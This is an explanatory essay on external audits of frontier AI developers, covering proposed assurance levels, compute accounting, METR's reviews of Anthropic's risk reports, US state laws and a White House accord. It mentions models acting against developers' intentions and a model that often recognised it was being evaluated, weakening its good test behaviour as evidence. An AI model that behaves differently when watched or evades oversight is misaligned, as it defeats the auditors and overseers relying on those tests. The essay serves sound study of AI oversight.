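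At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. They would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that the model they audited is the one customers use, since a company could otherwise give them a safer version.

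Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that some fields would not call AAL-1 an audit. Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, partly because it is hard to account for all of a company's computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its records explain 98% of what they did over 90 days. The other 2% is 180,000 chip-days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for

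180,000 × 86,400 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

California's law on frontier developers applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the gap is too small to hide the training of such a model from scratch. But retraining an existing model to drop its safeguards takes far less than 6 × 10^24 operations. AAL-3 auditors would need records good enough to rule out hidden runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 auditors would also have to find much smaller runs, even if the company had tampered with the records. This would require chips that can prove which programs they ran, and the auditors would have to take some of them apart to look for tampering.

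The two highest levels also depend on institutions. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors, payment from a source other than the audited company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. The estimated dates depend on significant investment beginning soon after January 2026. They look optimistic because several frontier developers are only now agreeing to hire any external auditor.

### Findings that expire

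An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, but a finding about a frontier system may be out of date within days. The developer can alter the system's behavior without changing the model, for example by adding a new tool or loosening a filter. If changes large enough to affect safety occur at random, once every two weeks on average, the chance that none occurs during a six-week audit is e^(−3), or about 5%.

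Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditors had reviewed it.

How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened. Software would continuously monitor the system's settings and behaviour for changes.

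The hard part is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors can set a threshold in money, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model's capabilities. If the threshold is too low, the auditors will be reviewing the system constantly, and if it is too high, customers will rely on findings about a system that has changed substantially since the audit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

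METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of the co-authors were from METR.

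In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR used both non-public evidence from Anthropic and public evidence, including its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model can complete.

Another of METR's reviews was less favourable. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) published the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change its public report.

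One worry about automated research is that it might produce more capable AI faster than people can make it safe. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

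Readers can see this conclusion but little of the evidence for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using confidential details to move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

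METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain about it, which makes the redactions matter more. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but outsiders have no way to find out.

Anthropic had more control over an earlier review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. A veto is still a problem because readers never learn about the reviews a company has blocked. New York employers who commission bias audits and keep them private create the same problem.

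Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto publication.

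It is less clear who pays. In 2025 METR said it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. If that policy still applies, METR's donors paid for the reviewers' time, but METR would still depend on Anthropic for equipment, office space and, above all, access.

The November review is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in terms of access, but it covered only one kind of risk at one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered more companies. This pilot assessed whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions.

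### The law and the White House accord

California and New York passed the first two US state laws on frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to commission an audit.

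New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. According to Brundage and colleagues, both laws fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and neither covers emotional dependence on chatbots.

Three major federal proposals on frontier AI were pending before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would not choose their own examiners.

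OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and omits some of the steps. An audit requirement, for instance, achieves little until someone has set the criteria and decided who is qualified to apply them.

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House accord on 29 September. The accord has no legal force, but Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino explains that it calls for four layers of oversight. The company first sets up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives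 reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and will aim to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

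The companies will hire auditors to assess controls based on standards that aren't due until a month later. The auditors could point out weak standards while they are still easy to change, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be assessing its own work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Criteria | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | The developer, if it uses one | Left to the developer's own framework | The public learns how far outsiders were involved |
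| White House accord | The developer | Whether the developer's own controls work | The independent board committee |
| METR's reviews of the August 2026 report | Anthropic | Whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claims about risk | The public, subject to redaction |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Open at lower levels; independent selection at AAL-4 | Law, industry standards, the company's policies and the auditors' own tests | Directors, executives and sometimes regulators in full; the public in summary |

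The chief executive of Schellman, the firm that certified AWS, thinks the accord is too vague. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. A developer could keep its promise either by hiring a team for a year or by buying three weeks of testing.

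### Payment by the audited company

A developer that pays its auditor can also replace it. Making the fee independent of the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income may be treated as a threat to the auditor's independence. A firm that audited all six companies in the accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which exceeds both limits. For a client that pays $1 million to provide less than 10% of a firm's income, the firm must earn more than $10 million in total. A large accounting firm easily earns that much, but a small group of specialists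 probably does not.

Alternatively, developers could pay into a common fund that assigns and pays the auditors. A similar arrangement seems to have made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026, but the companies are to hire the accord's first auditors directly.

An auditor can depend on the company it audits even if it takes no fee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it keeps its role only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw.

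Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak because a bank cannot send its supervisors away, while Anthropic could presumably end METR's access. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check. Even a reviewer who cannot stop a company can tell outsiders things they would not otherwise know, and METR has published at least two conclusions less favourable than Anthropic's own, on the February risk report and on the early warning threshold.

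Someone other than the company's managers could also choose the reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Such a request would give the reviewer some independence from the managers, even if Anthropic still paid for the review.

### Too few qualified auditors

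Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees of a developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. This is a reasonable compromise if the lead auditor knows enough to challenge the subcontractor.

If every company in the accord hosted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 people in total. Each person would need rare technical skills and few ties to the company, and the teams would probably cover only part of what AAL-2 requires.

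Desai argues that audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and evidence. Anthropic is working with different kinds of evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Combining expertise in this way is probably the quickest way to expand the supply of auditors, but someone still has to take responsibility for the overall conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor do this.

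They also want an accreditation programme for auditors. A strict programme would leave fewer auditors in the short term, while a lenient one could approve firms that can check approval records but cannot tell whether a safety test is any good. It seems better to start by auditing only the most capable systems than to require audits everywhere and accept any available auditor.

### Access and secrecy

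A developer that opens its systems to auditors gives thieves another way in. Companies already face this problem when they let a possible buyer inspect confidential files before a merger. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions like those used in mergers, such as monitored laptops, secure rooms on company premises, and separate auditors for different parts of the business. Special hardware can also let auditors test a model without copying it or showing the developer their tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

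Auditors also have secrets to protect, since a developer could train its model on their test questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on the auditors' tests without consent. Auditors could also put distinctive text in their tests and later check whether a model had learned it.

If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what they could not see. Financial auditors do something similar when they qualify a conclusion or decline to give one. Assuming the worst gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but only if readers find out about the refusal.

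Redactions in a public report are easier to accept if someone else independent can read the full version. Accountants do not publish their working papers, but in the United States the PCAOB can inspect them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which could examine audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, the public has to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, while METR relies on Anthropic to show it everything relevant.

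According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter to the quality of an audit, as well as access.

### Audits that give false comfort

Supporters of outside audits can point to faults that outsiders have found. Brundage and colleagues report that UK and US government institutes found safety problems before release and that developers then addressed them. These cases show that outside testing can help, but they don't show how many problems the testers missed.

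The chatbot refused all 500 requests for help with cyberattacks, but this result could be falsely reassuring. Even if auditors chose the requests at random, they could be only 95% confident that the chatbot would comply with fewer than 0.6% of similar ones. If the true rate were 0.6%, a criminal who made 500 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A determined criminal would also learn from each refusal, which makes the test result even less reassuring.

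Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, scope and exclusions. This would help specialists, but other readers may remember only that the company passed. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades, because the public expects them to guarantee that there is no fraud, when they promise much less.

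Audits can give false comfort, but clear reports are a better remedy than having no audits, which would leave outsiders relying on what the companies choose to publish, including their own system cards. The White House accord requires reports to a board committee but not to the public. A developer could advertise that it has an external auditor, and its customers might never learn whether that auditor spent three weeks testing one chatbot or a year inside the company.
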